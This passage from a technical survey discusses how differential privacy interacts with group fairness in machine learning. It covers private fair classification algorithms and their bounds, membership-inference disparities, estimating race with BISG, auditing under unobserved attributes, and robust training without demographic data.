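Group weights, group-specific clipping and group-robust training all need each training record's protected attribute, while global scaling and ordinary tuning need it only to check the results. Another option is to replace DP-SGD with PATE, which trains many models on separate parts of the data and releases only noisy totals of their votes. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* cites a comparison in which PATE caused milder disparities than DP-SGD under similar privacy budgets.

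### Unequal protection under one budget

A single ε gives everyone the same worst-case guarantee, but some people's records may be much harder to detect than that guarantee requires. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how the real risk of membership inference varies between groups.

The researchers trained 400 models, each on a random half of the records, and used the results to set a separate loss cut-off for each record. An exact test would require training hundreds of models with and without each record, which is far too slow for a whole dataset. They define a record's risk as twice the attack's accuracy minus one, so guessing gives a risk of zero. The table shows the difference in average risk between the most and least exposed groups, in percentage points, with ε = 10 for both private methods.

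| Dataset | Ordinary training | DP-SGD | Modified DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.92 | 3.54 | 2.92 |
| Adult | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Law school | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| UTKFace | 1.75 | 1.19 | 0.74 |

DP-SGD narrowed the differences but did not remove them. They are small in practice, since a difference of 3.54 in risk means the attack was right about 1.8 percentage points more often for one group than for another.

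Groups that contributed more to the model's updates tended to be at greater risk, so the modified method gives them a lower clipping bound. The method had almost no effect on accuracy on Adult and the law school data, but lowered it from 94.5% to 92.6% on MNIST and from 86.8% to 84.6% on UTKFace, a set of face images.

Xu and colleagues equalise accuracy losses with a clipping rule that does roughly the opposite, letting groups with large gradients keep more influence. Their algorithm scales its noise to the highest clipping bound, so a group with half that bound gets protection equivalent to about ε/2 at each step, while the group with the highest bound gets the weaker protection of ε. The people whose accuracy the method improves therefore have the weakest privacy protection in the dataset, though it is still within the promised budget.

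## Methods that enforce fairness and differential privacy together

A lender that trains its model with DP-SGD and then corrects the disparity with an ordinary fairness method may break the privacy guarantee. Choosing group thresholds, for example, requires counting the approvals in each group, and exact counts can reveal an individual's group. If the lender makes the model fair first and adds noise afterwards, the noise can bring the disparity back. Researchers have therefore designed algorithms to provide fairness and privacy together, although no useful algorithm can guarantee both perfectly.

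### Why perfect fairness and pure privacy are incompatible

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, argued that an algorithm cannot satisfy both pure differential privacy (δ = 0) and equal opportunity and still do better than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same decision. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, found a gap in their proof. They had constructed a population on which a classifier was meant to be unfair, but both groups had a true positive rate of 100%, so the classifier satisfied equal opportunity. Agarwal then proved a stronger result that covers most group fairness criteria.

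1. Suppose an algorithm M sometimes produces the classifier h from a dataset D. Pure differential privacy requires Pr[M(D) = h] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) = h] for any D′ that differs in one record. The right-hand side cannot be zero, so M must sometimes produce h from D′ too.
2. A series of one-record changes leads from D to any other dataset of the same size. M must therefore sometimes produce h whatever the data.
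3. If M guarantees that every classifier it produces is fair on the data it received, h must be fair on every dataset.
4. Unless h is constant, it refuses some person in one group and approves some person in the other. In a dataset made up almost entirely of people like these two, h refuses nearly all of one group and approves nearly all of the other, even if most of those refused would have repaid and most of those approved would have defaulted. So h is unfair on that dataset, and only constant classifiers are left.

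A tolerance for small gaps does not help by itself, because the gap in the last step is close to 100 percentage points. A larger ε does not help either, because the argument depends on whether M could ever produce h, however unlikely that is. With 1,000 records and ε = 1, replacing the whole dataset can reduce the probability of h to about e^−1000, but not to zero.

One way to avoid the conflict is to accept a small chance of an unfair result. An algorithm can then satisfy pure differential privacy, keep the gap small in nearly every run and still make useful predictions. Another way is to allow δ above zero. The first step of the argument then fails, because a result with probability up to δ on one dataset may be impossible on a neighbouring one. For instance, the algorithm could measure the gap with bounded noise, which guarantees in every run that the true gap is close to the measured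 one.

Even then, exact equality remains unattainable. Suppose a blind classifier approves exactly 40% of each group in the training data. Moving any one person to the other group makes the two rates unequal, so an algorithm that guarantees exact parity could never produce this classifier from the changed data. If the algorithm is also differentially private, it can produce such classifiers from the original data with a total probability of at most δ. *Differentially Private Post-Processing for Fair Regression* (2024) explains that exact parity requires precise statistics about each group, while differential privacy permits only noisy ones.

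### The first joint algorithms

*Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first algorithms that guarantee both differential privacy and approximate equalized odds. The paper considers a company that holds customers' ordinary data and a regulator that holds data on their race. Cryptography can hide race from the company during training, but the finished model may still reveal it. A support vector machine, for example, stores some of its training records as part of the model.

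The main guarantee covers only the protected attribute. It compares datasets that differ only in one person's group, so the company can learn little about a person's race beyond what general patterns suggest.

The simpler algorithm is a private version of Hardt and colleagues' correction. It first trains a classifier without the protected attribute. It then counts the people with each combination of decision, group and true label. With two groups, there are eight counts, and the algorithm adds Laplace noise with an average size of 2/ε people to each. Finally, it uses the noisy counts to choose a probability of approval for each combination of group and original decision. These probabilities minimise the estimated error while keeping the estimated gaps within a tolerance. This last step uses only the noisy counts, so it causes no further privacy loss.

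The paper's theorem limits the damage from the noise. With two groups and 95% certainty, the private version's error rate exceeds that of the non-private correction by at most

244 / (mε),

where m is the total number of records. Each gap in true or false positive rates exceeds the target by at most

41 / (kε − 20),

where k is the number of people in the smaller of the two subgroups being compared. With 10,000 records and ε = 1, the extra error is at most 2.4 percentage points. The limit on the extra gap is about 2 points if the smallest subgroup has 2,000 people, 8.5 points if it has 500 and 51 points if it has 100. Accuracy thus depends on the size of the whole dataset, while fairness depends on the smallest subgroup. These are worst-case figures. Noise of about two people per count would usually move a rate in a subgroup of 100 by only one or two points.

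This algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy for the protected attribute and achieves approximate fairness with high probability, so it uses the first way around the impossibility result. However, it requires each new person's group as an input, and it may perform worse than the best fair classifier even without noise.

The second algorithm, a private version of exponentiated gradient, can produce a blind classifier. It works like a game between a Learner and an Auditor. In each round, the Auditor measures the current classifier's gaps, adds Laplace noise to the measurements and puts more weight on the fairness limits that the classifier violates. The Learner then picks a new classifier at random, strongly favoring those with low weighted error. The final classifier is a random mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds.

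More rounds bring the result closer to the best fair classifier when there is no privacy requirement, but under a fixed privacy budget they also add noise to each round, so they may not help. This creates a trade-off between fairness and error that depends on B, the most weight the Auditor can put on fairness. A larger B lowers the guaranteed limit on unfairness by shrinking a 1/B term, but raises the limit on extra error in proportion.

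Jagielski and colleagues show that B no longer matters if the classifier can use the protected attribute when making decisions. This holds at least for equal false positive rates, when the set of possible classifiers includes some that decide by group alone. They also prove that one person's record can affect the error of the best fair classifier much more when the classifier cannot use the attribute, so estimating that error privately requires more noise. A lender that ignores the attribute therefore loses more accuracy when it also requires privacy.

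### Correcting separate private classifiers

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2024), in *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications*, protect whole records, not just the protected attribute. Their method starts with two classifiers, one for each group, trained with DP-SGD. It also needs the training records, the size of each group (which it treats as public) and each new person's group.

The method first calculates its classifier's approval rate for each group. It adds Laplace noise with an average size of 1/(n_a × ε_a) to each rate, where n_a is the size of group a and ε_a is a small part of the privacy budget. It then changes decisions at random to move both rates to their midpoint.

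The lender with approval rates of 56% and 32% would aim for 44% in both groups. Ignoring the noise, it would turn each approval in group 1 into a refusal with probability 12/56, or 21%, and each refusal in group 2 into an approval with probability 12/68, or 18%. At ε_a = 0.05, the noise in each rate would average 20 percentage points with 100 people per group and 0.2 percentage points with 10,000.

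The total budget is the ε used in training plus the two small budgets for the approval rates. The expected gap between the groups is at most the sum, over both groups, of

1 / (n_a × ε_a) + 1 / (2√n_a).

The first term accounts for the privacy noise and the second for the records being only a sample of the population. For groups of 10,000 and 20,000 people with ε_a = 0.05, the limit is 1.2 percentage points. If the smaller group had 100 people, the limit would be about 25 percentage points.

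Ghoukasian and Asoodeh prove that, without noise, no method can equalise approval rates while changing decisions for a smaller total share of the two groups than theirs. But their method can lose more accuracy than necessary, because it chooses at random whose decisions to change and so affects strong applicants as often as borderline ones. In the earlier worked example, a single threshold is right 71.25% of the time. Moving both groups to a 50% approval rate at random would lower accuracy to 65%, while using a separate threshold for each group to reach the same rate would lower it only to 70%.

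The table compares the method with DP-FERMI, a method by Lowy and colleagues that adds a fairness penalty to private training. The DP-FERMI results use the penalty that gave the accuracy closest to the other method's. Each cell gives accuracy, then the gap in approval rates in percentage points.

| Dataset and total ε | Separate classifiers, corrected | DP-FERMI |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, ε = 3 | 77.63%, 0.74 | 77.70%, 1.82 |
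| Adult, ε = 9 | 77.90%, 0.91 | 77.82%, 1.21 |
| Credit card default, ε = 3 | 78.44%, 0.86 | 78.46%, 1.93 |
| Credit card default, ε = 9 | 79.00%, 0.56 | 78.95%, 1.05 |

The gaps are very small, but the classifiers have learned little. About 76% of people in Adult have incomes of $50,000 or less, and about 78% of people in the credit card data did not default. A classifier that predicted the majority outcome for everyone would therefore be almost as accurate as these models, with no gap and no privacy risk.

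### A private correction for several classes

*Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) introduces DP2DP, a method for classifiers with more than two possible outcomes, such as routine, urgent and emergency care. The method takes a set of records with known outcomes, a second set that needs only features and group membership, and a limit ρ on the largest difference between two groups in how often they receive any one outcome.

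The first phase uses the labelled records to build a private model of each outcome's probability. It can train the model with DP-SGD or add noise to the outputs of an existing one. The second phase uses the other records to make a noisy estimate of each group's share of the population. It then uses the same records to find a correction λ_k for each outcome k through a series of noisy gradient steps. The fairness problem contains a maximum whose slope changes abruptly, so the method replaces it with a smooth approximation that suits gradient training.

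For a new person with features x in group s, coded as +1 or −1, the classifier picks the outcome with the highest value of

π_s × p_k(x, s) − s × λ_k,

where p_k is the estimated probability of outcome k and π_s is the group's estimated share of the population. A positive λ_k makes outcome k less likely for one group and more likely for the other. With only two outcomes, this rule reduces to the group thresholds derived earlier, with t equal to the difference between the two corrections. It therefore changes borderline decisions first, which should cost less accuracy than changing decisions at random.

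The two phases use records from different people, so the total ε is the larger of the two budgets, not their sum. The second phase may protect members of the smaller group less than the stated ε implies. It draws from both groups equally often, so members of a group that makes up a tenth of the data come up five times as often as the average person, but the privacy formula uses the average rate.

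Say and colleagues prove that the expected gap exceeds ρ by at most a constant times log(N)/√N, where N is the number of records in the second set. This bound holds however poor the first model is, and its rate is nearly the best known without privacy. Increasing N from 10,000 to a million would make the bound on the excess nearly seven times smaller. The constant depends on the size of the smallest group and on the noise.

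On Adult, at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, DP2DP made fewer errors than DP-FERMI and another private method at a similar or smaller gap. On synthetic data with six outcomes, its results at ε = 0.46 were close to those of its non-private version. The fairness theorem assumes gradient steps no larger than 0.00002 for the smoothing used in the experiments, but the actual steps ranged from 0.1 to 1. The results are evidence that the method works in practice, but they do not test the theorem.

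### Training against an attacker

Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, take a different approach that involves no privacy budget. They train three neural networks together. A generator transforms each person's features, a predictor uses the result to predict the outcome, and a discriminator tries to guess the person's sex from it. The generator learns to minimise

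α × prediction error + β × failure to fool the discriminator + γ × gap in average scores,

where the three weights add up to 1 and the training procedure adjusts them automatically. To measure privacy, the researchers then train a separate attacker to guess people's sex from the predictor's scores. They treat 50% accuracy as ideal.

The table compares their method with adding Gaussian noise to the data. Each cell gives the classifier's accuracy, the percentage-point gap in positive decisions, and the attacker's accuracy.

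| Dataset | Adversarial method | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.2%, 1.6, 67.2% | 82.7%, 7.8, 68.1% |
| COMPAS | 67.1%, 3.6, 54.8% | 60.9%, 6.9, 80.4% |
| Gender pay gap | 91.7%, 1.4, 65.4% | 88.9%, 11.2, 79.2% |
| German credit | 81.8%, 2.7, 62.7% | 81.0%, 4.1, 81.7% |
| MEPS | 97.6%, 12.6, 57.2% | 94.3%, 1.8, 60.4% |

The method looks better on nearly every measure, but the attacker's accuracy is hard to interpret. In the COMPAS data, 80.9% of people are male, so always guessing "male" would be right that often. The attacker's 80.4% accuracy against Gaussian noise is therefore consistent with having learned nothing, and its 54.8% accuracy against the adversarial method may only mean that the attack was badly tuned. In Adult, about 67% of people are men, which is almost exactly the attacker's accuracy on that dataset. Balanced accuracy would have avoided this problem.

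Even a well-measured attack shows only what one attacker achieved with one kind of information. Ekanayake and colleagues call their attack "white-box", but it uses only the predicted scores. Someone who could see the transformed features or compare two versions of the model could learn more. An average result over everyone can also hide a few people whose sex the scores reveal clearly.

The test does not measure membership inference either. A model's outputs could reveal nothing about anyone's sex and still reveal whose records were used to train it. Differential privacy protects the training records but not new applicants, so an organisation worried about both risks would need both differential privacy and a test of what the model's outputs reveal.

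The fairness results are uneven too. On MEPS, the method's 12.6-point gap is larger than the 11.9-point gap in the original labels. On the pay data, the gap in positive decisions is only 1.4 points, but the gap in true positive rates is 33 points. The researchers averaged only the five most accurate of 50 configurations that met their limits on unfairness and attack success, or came closest to doing so, so an organisation that trains the model once may get worse results.

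### How the data affect the trade-off

Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, find that privacy noise can widen a disparity, leave it unchanged or narrow it, depending on the data. They measure how easily the best possible classifier can tell the two outcomes apart within each group. This measure, called Chernoff information, is simple if each outcome's data follow a bell curve with the same spread:

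C = d² / (8(v + η²)).

Here d is the distance between the two outcomes' averages, v is the variance of the original data and η² is the variance of the noise. A higher C means easier classification. The "Chernoff difference" is the difference in C between the groups, and it is zero when both groups are equally easy to classify.

Noise harms a group most when its data are tightly packed, with a small d and a small v. The noise widens the difference between groups if that group was already slightly harder to classify, and narrows it if the group was much easier to classify.

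The researchers give one example of each of the three patterns in their theorem. The table shows the lowest possible error rates in these examples, calculated from the formulas for η² = 1. Each cell gives the error rate without noise, then with noise.

| Pattern in the Chernoff difference | Error, group P | Error, group Q | Error gap (points) | Chernoff difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, then slowly falls | 0.03%, 0.08% | 0.1%, 7.4% | 0.1, 7.3 | 1.26, 3.88 |
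| Falls quickly to zero, then rises slightly | 18.0%, 19.2% | 0.0%, 12.2% | 18.0, 7.0 | 11.10, 0.30 |
| Falls steadily | 0.06%, 1.8% | 20.2%, 33.4% | 20.2, 31.6 | 4.89, 2.10 |

In the second example, noise narrows the gap mostly by making predictions much worse for group Q, which had almost no errors without it. The researchers call this "free fairness" because, at some levels of accuracy, the noisy data allowed a smaller gap than the original data did, though people in group Q might object to the term.

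The choice of measure matters in the third example, where the Chernoff difference falls by more than half but the gap in error rates grows from 20 to 32 points. Chernoff information reflects the ratio between the groups' error rates, not the difference between them, and that ratio falls from over 300 to about 18. Nichani and colleagues acknowledge this distinction and use the Chernoff difference mainly to predict how much accuracy a lender must give up for each reduction in the gap.

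On six numerical features from Adult, noise barely changed the Chernoff difference. On handwritten digits, where one "group" was the task of telling 3s from 4s and the other was telling 7s from 9s, the difference fell steadily as noise increased. These results don't show how DP-SGD would affect the same data, because the analysis adds noise to the features, does not state an ε, and assumes a separate classifier for each group and equal shares of positive and negative labels. It also describes the best classifier possible with unlimited data, so it leaves out the harm that noise does to a group because the group has few records.

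The effect of privacy on gaps between groups depends on the training objective as well as the data. Hansen and colleagues found that, with group-robust training, privacy narrowed these gaps in four of five datasets. In the fifth, the model predicted share-price volatility from recordings of earnings calls, and only 12% of the speakers were women. The gap in prediction error between men and women grew from 0.22 to 0.42 at ε ≈ 1.

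### Reading a three-way frontier

Researchers often present such results as a frontier, the set of options where improving accuracy, fairness or privacy means worsening at least one of the others. The easiest way to read a frontier is to fix ε and follow the trade-off between accuracy and the fairness gap, then repeat this for another ε. The table shows this trade-off for DP-FERMI on the Adult dataset, using Ghoukasian and Asoodeh's figures. Each cell gives accuracy, then the fairness gap in percentage points.

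| Fairness penalty | ε = 3 | ε = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.0%, 10.2 | 80.9%, 9.4 |
| 1 | 78.6%, 4.6 | 79.2%, 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 78.2%, 2.7 | 78.1%, 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 76.7%, 1.0 | 76.9%, 0.3 |

At ε = 3, cutting the gap from 10.2 points to 4.6 lowers accuracy by 1.4 points, or about 0.25 for each point of gap removed. Cutting it from 4.6 to 2.7 lowers accuracy by slightly less per point, but cutting it from 2.7 to 1.0 lowers accuracy by about 0.9 per point and leaves it close to the 76% that a constant classifier would achieve. Tripling ε changes accuracy by less than one point in every row. A lender might therefore prefer ε = 3, which limits what an observer can learn far more than ε = 9 does.

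At ε = 3, their own method has 77.6% accuracy and a gap of 0.7 points, both better than the last row. At ε = 9, their method is more accurate, but DP-FERMI with the largest penalty has a smaller gap.

Comparing frontiers from different papers is riskier. An ε of 1 is a weaker guarantee when it covers only the protected attribute than when it covers the whole record. A method with no privacy budget, measured by an attacker's accuracy, cannot be plotted on the same privacy axis because that accuracy is not on the same scale as ε. Small differences in the gap may also be due to chance. The German credit data cover 1,000 people, about 310 of them women. If a researcher tests a model on a fifth of the data, one changed decision moves the women's approval rate by about 1.6 points, and the adversarial method's average gap on these data was only 2.7 points.

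The usual benchmarks also leave out the hardest cases. All five of Ekanayake and colleagues' datasets compare men with women and have two possible outcomes. Both groups usually have hundreds or thousands of members, so the noise in group statistics stays small. A bank that wanted to protect older women who belong to a small ethnic minority might have only a few dozen of their records, and the guarantees in this section would then mean little. The benchmarks also record everyone's sex, so they can't test how these methods perform when many people decline to state their group or when an organisation never asked.

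## Estimating demographic data or doing without it

Most methods for correcting a disparity require data on people's race, sex or age, but many organisations never collect it. US law generally bars lenders from recording the race of applicants for credit cards, car loans or student loans, except for voluntary answers used only to check compliance. Health insurers lack data on race for most of their members, partly because collecting it is expensive and partly because people fear discrimination. An organisation without this data can estimate it from other information or use a method that doesn't need it.

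### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The best-known estimate in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two kinds of census data: the racial make-up of people with each surname, and where members of each racial group live. For race r, surname s and location g,

Pr(r | s, g) = Pr(r | s) × Pr(g | r) / Σ Pr(r′ | s) × Pr(g | r′),

where the sum runs over all racial groups r′. The table applies this to someone named Smith. The surname figures come from the 2010 census, and the neighbourhood is invented.

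| | White | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people named Smith | 70.9% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Residents of this neighbourhood, per million members of the group nationally | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| Product | 1,418 | 2,310 | 180 |
| BISG estimate | 36% | 59% | 5% |

The surname alone suggests that this person is white, but the address makes it more likely that they are Black.

Multiplying the two figures assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This can fail if, for example, Chinese and Indian families, whom the census data group together as Asian, live in different neighbourhoods. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a proposal by Greengard and Gelman to replace the assumption with voter records that show surname and location together. Rare names are also a difficulty because,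 according to *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, the census list covers only surnames with at least 100 bearers. The same paper notes that researchers have used BISG to study lending, policing, eviction and voter turnout.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) used BISG in an investigation that led to a $98 million settlement with the car-loan lender Ally in 2013. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes the method as more accurate than surnames or addresses alone. But a method can classify people fairly well and still misestimate the disparities between groups. BISG tended to exaggerate these disparities in tests on mortgage data, where applicants' race is known.

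### How estimates distort a measured disparity

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains the exaggeration with an example. Two neighbourhoods have 100 loan applicants each. In the richer neighbourhood, 70 applicants belong to group 1 and 30 to group 0. In the poorer one, 30 belong to group 1 and 70 to group 0. An auditor knows these shares but not which group any applicant belongs to.

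Suppose the lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and no one in the poorer one. The true approval rates are 70% for group 1 and 30% for group 0, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns each person to the likeliest group puts everyone in the richer neighbourhood in group 1 and everyone in the poorer one in group 0. The auditor therefore measures a gap of 100 points.

Chen and colleagues propose weighting by probability instead. Each applicant in the richer neighbourhood then counts as 0.7 of a person in group 1 and 0.3 of a person in group 0. The estimated approval rate for group u is

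Σ Pr(A_i = u | Z_i) × Y_i / Σ Pr(A_i = u | Z_i),

where Z_i is what the auditor knows about applicant i, here the neighbourhood, and Y_i is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. In this case, weighting gives the correct gap of 40 points.

The table adds cases in which the lender treats neighbours from different groups differently. The first two rows are Chen and colleagues' examples, and the other two extend them. All figures are gaps in approval rates, in percentage points.

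| Approval rates, richer then poorer neighbourhood | True gap | Likeliest group | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0% for both groups | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Group 1: 70%, 20%. Group 0: 80%, 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Group 1: 80%, 30%. Group 0: 70%, 20% | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |
| Group 1: 60%, 60%. Group 0: 40%, 40% | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

Weighting is correct if the lender's decisions do not depend on group once the auditor has accounted for the proxies. Otherwise, the error in a group's estimated rate is

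−(average covariance, within neighbourhoods, between group membership and approval) / Pr(A = u).

Weighting therefore overstates the gap if group 0 does better than its neighbours and understates it if group 0 does worse. In the last row, the lender discriminates against group 0 everywhere, and weighting misses most of the gap. Assigning the most likely group gives a closer estimate, but it is still far too low. Either figure could easily mislead an auditor looking for direct discrimination.

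Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. The public data omit surnames, so the researchers estimated race from census tracts (small neighbourhoods) alone. Assigning people to a group overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Most people lived in tracts where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, as in the third row of the table.

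Auditors sometimes assign a person to a group only when the estimated probability exceeds a cut-off such as 90%, and drop everyone else. In the mortgage data, this excluded 63% of applicants and made the overstatement worse, because the remaining applicants lived in the most segregated areas. A cut-off of 50% gave a smaller error, but only because two opposite errors partly cancelled out, which might not happen elsewhere.

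A newer correction, BIRDiE, uses surnames to separate the effects of race and location. It assumes that surnames do not affect the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Differences in outcomes between neighbours with different surnames then reveal differences by race. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues report that adding BIRDiE to BISG reduced the error in estimated racial differences in party registration by up to 84% in North Carolina's voter file. The assumption would fail if, for example, loan officers treated people of the same race differently because of their names.

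### The range of disparities that fit the data

Without an assumption of this kind, even unlimited data usually cannot settle the size of a disparity. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculate the full range of gaps that fit what an auditor knows. In a neighbourhood with n applicants, m of them from group 1 and k of them approved, the number of approved applicants from group 1 must lie between

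max(0, m + k − n) and min(m, k).

In the second row of the table, the lender approves 73 people in the richer neighbourhood and 27 in the poorer one. Group 1 could make up 43 to 70 of the approvals in the richer neighbourhood and 0 to 27 in the poorer one. The gap could therefore be anything from 14 points in favour of group 0 to 94 points in favour of group 1. In the first row, where everyone in a neighbourhood gets the same decision, the gap is exactly 40 points.

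Better proxies also narrow the range. Kallus and colleagues used county and income as proxies for race in 14,903 mortgage applications, and could not rule out a gap of zero between any racial group and the rest. Adding surnames would probably have narrowed the range. They then used genetic data as the proxy for 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. This range was narrow enough to show that a dosing algorithm correctly recommended a high dose to Asian patients less often than to others. But the more reliable audit used a more intrusive proxy, since genetic data are themselves highly sensitive.

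### Correcting a classifier with inferred attributes

An organisation may also use estimated attributes to correct its classifier. Suppose the lender introduced earlier, which approves 56% of group 1 and 32% of group 0, has equal numbers of applicants from each group and misidentifies the group of a quarter of them at random. It measures approval rates of 50% and 38%, a gap of 12 points instead of 24. To close the measured gap, it lowers the approval rate by 6 points for people it believes belong to group 1 and raises it by 6 points for the others. A quarter of each group gets the wrong adjustment. If the changes fall evenly within each inferred group, the true rates become 53% and 35%. The lender now measures no gap, but the true gap is still 18 points.

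Wang and Singh (2025), in *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, measured how errors in inferred demographic data affect fairness methods. In data on reoffending and credit card default, they replaced some people's true race or sex with the other value, at 11 levels of accuracy from 0% to 100%. At each level, they tested equal accuracy for both groups, higher accuracy for the advantaged group, and higher accuracy for the disadvantaged group. They then applied six fairness methods and evaluated the results using the true attribute.

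Fairness generally improved as the inferred attribute became more accurate, while the classifiers' accuracy hardly changed. Group thresholds gave the fairest results when more than 90% of the inferred labels were right, but had no clear advantage at 70–80%. The pattern of error made little difference.

A third test used real inference models. The task was to predict the party of 736 US politicians from their tweets. Three models inferred each politician's sex from tweets or images, with balanced accuracies of 72% to 77%. All three were much better at recognising men than women. The table shows the lower group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the higher group's. Without correction, this ratio was 52%.

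| Fairness method | Using inferred sex, three models | Using true sex |
|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | 70.4–71.3% | 93.9% |
| Reweighing | 69.5–71.8% | 90.8% |
| Resampling | 68.1–69.9% | 89.9% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 72.1–73.3% | 89.4% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 67.4–68.2% | 86.2% |
| Disparate impact remover | 67.2–68.3% | 84.3% |

Every method helped even with inferred sex, but often only about half as much as with true sex. With true sex, all six met the common rule of thumb that the ratio should be at least 80%, but none did with inferred sex. The test set held only about 150 politicians, so small differences between methods mean little.

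Wang and Singh recommend using an inferred attribute only if it is at least 75% accurate, and suggest the disparate impact remover when accuracy is near that level because errors affect it least. This table does not support either recommendation well. The disparate impact remover lost the least when sex was inferred, mainly because it achieved the least with true sex. Wang and Singh also found that fairness changed steadily with accuracy between 70% and 80%, so 75% is a convenient cut-off rather than a point where the methods start to work.

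### The privacy objection to estimates

An estimate of race creates sensitive data about people who never provided it, including some who chose not to. They may not know the estimate exists and so may be unable to correct it. If the lender records the Smith in the earlier example as Black, it has a 41% chance of being wrong. Mistakes are also more common for some people than others. Wang and Singh cite evidence that BISG performs poorly for people who change their surname after marrying someone of another race.

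BISG uses only public statistics and names and addresses that the organisation already holds, so it reveals nothing that the organisation could not work out anyway. But a finished list of estimates makes misuse much easier and can be stolen. For some surnames, the estimates are nearly certain. In the 2010 census, 98.6% of people named Zhen were Asian or Pacific Islander. Differential privacy in the census would not prevent these inferences, because it doesn't hide general facts such as the racial makeup of a surname.

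The objection is weaker if the organisation uses the estimates only to calculate totals and then deletes them. BISG suits this use. *Racial and ethnic disparities in workers’ compensation claims rates*, which adds up the probabilities across injured workers, notes that the method is not designed to assign a race to individual records. Quantification, the subject of *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021), estimates what share of a set of people belongs to a group without trying to label each person correctly. An auditor can apply it separately to approved and refused applicants and derive each group's approval rate from the results. Encryption can add protection, as in LinkedIn's use of BISG.

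Using estimates to decide individual cases is harder to defend. If a lender sets a different threshold for each group, a wrong guess about an applicant's group can lead it to deny them a loan. The experiments on participatory systems showed that guessing an attribute patients have withheld can also make medical predictions worse.

### Training for the worst-off part of the data

Distributionally robust optimization resembles the group-robust training described earlier, but it avoids estimates by protecting every sufficiently large group at once. A simple version chooses a share α, such as 10%, and minimises

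the largest average loss in any subset that contains at least a share α of the records.

The 10% of the data with the highest average loss consists of the records with the highest individual losses, so the algorithm can find it without knowing anyone's group. At each step, it calculates every record's loss, selects the worst 10% and changes the model to reduce their average loss. No group that makes up at least 10% of the data can have a higher average loss than these records, so their average is an upper limit on the training loss of every such group, whether it consists of women, older people or people the developer didn't think to check.

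Wrong labels can make this method fail. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training records have the wrong label. A model that has learned the true pattern will have high losses on those records. They could then make up half of the worst 10%, and training would push the model to reproduce their wrong labels. A larger α dilutes the errors but weakens the protection for small groups. A flexible model may also memorise the mislabelled records, which would make membership inference easier.

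Adversarially reweighted learning, by Lahoti and colleagues, tries to reduce this problem by training a second model, using only the features and labels, to give more weight to regions of the data where the classifier does badly. If the second model is simple, it can pick out a group whose members share recognisable features but cannot easily single out scattered errors. The method works only if the features contain traces of the disadvantaged group.

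Both methods also assume that the people with the highest losses are those who need help. On the Adult income data, ordinary models are less accurate for men than for women, so robust training would tend to concentrate on men. But the usual concern with these data is that models predict high incomes for too few women.

### Learning groups from the data

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, use an algorithm that forms its own groups. A small neural network, the group classifier, assigns each person to a group based on their features, and each group has its own logistic regression model to make predictions. The algorithm trains all the models together, so the groups change as the predictions improve. An extra term in the objective keeps the groups similar in size, because otherwise most people tend to end up in one group.

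The goal is to meet the fair use conditions for the learned groups: each group should do at least as well with its own model as with a single model for everyone or with another group's model. With two groups, the simplified objective for each person amounts to maximising

(error of the other group's model) − 3 × (error of the assigned model).

The objective improves when a model gets worse at predicting for people outside its group, so training can reduce envy without helping anyone.

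The table compares accuracy on three datasets. The second column of results uses a separate model for each value of the true attribute. The third uses groups from a standard clustering algorithm, which puts people with similar features together.

| Dataset and true attribute | One model | Split by true attribute | Split by clustering | Learned groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 81.3% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
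| German credit, sex | 70.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% | 74.2% |
| Bank marketing, age | 88.9% | 88.8% | 88.9% | 90.2% |

The learned groups did best on all three, and splitting by the true attribute did worse than using one model. On the German credit data, the split left only about 230 women to train on. But clustering achieved most of the improvement on two of the datasets, so much of the benefit may come from a more flexible model rather than from socially meaningful groups. On data about violent reoffending, Cai and colleagues report two accuracies for their method, 81.9% and 83.2%, both below clustering's 83.8%. They also chose the settings for each dataset using the same fairness score they reported, which favours their method.

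Across three datasets, the learned groups had no violations of the fair use conditions, while each competing method that used true attributes had at least one. This comparison is uneven because two groups require only four checks, whereas the most detailed competitor on Adult had 12 groups, which require 144 checks, and it failed one of them.

The theory also offers limited reassurance. Cai and colleagues prove that learned groups can do worse than a split by the true attribute by at most three times a measure of how much the two sets of groups differ. Learned groups are guaranteed to do at least as well when the features determine the true attribute and the group classifier can learn that relationship, but the organisation could then have inferred everyone's attribute anyway.

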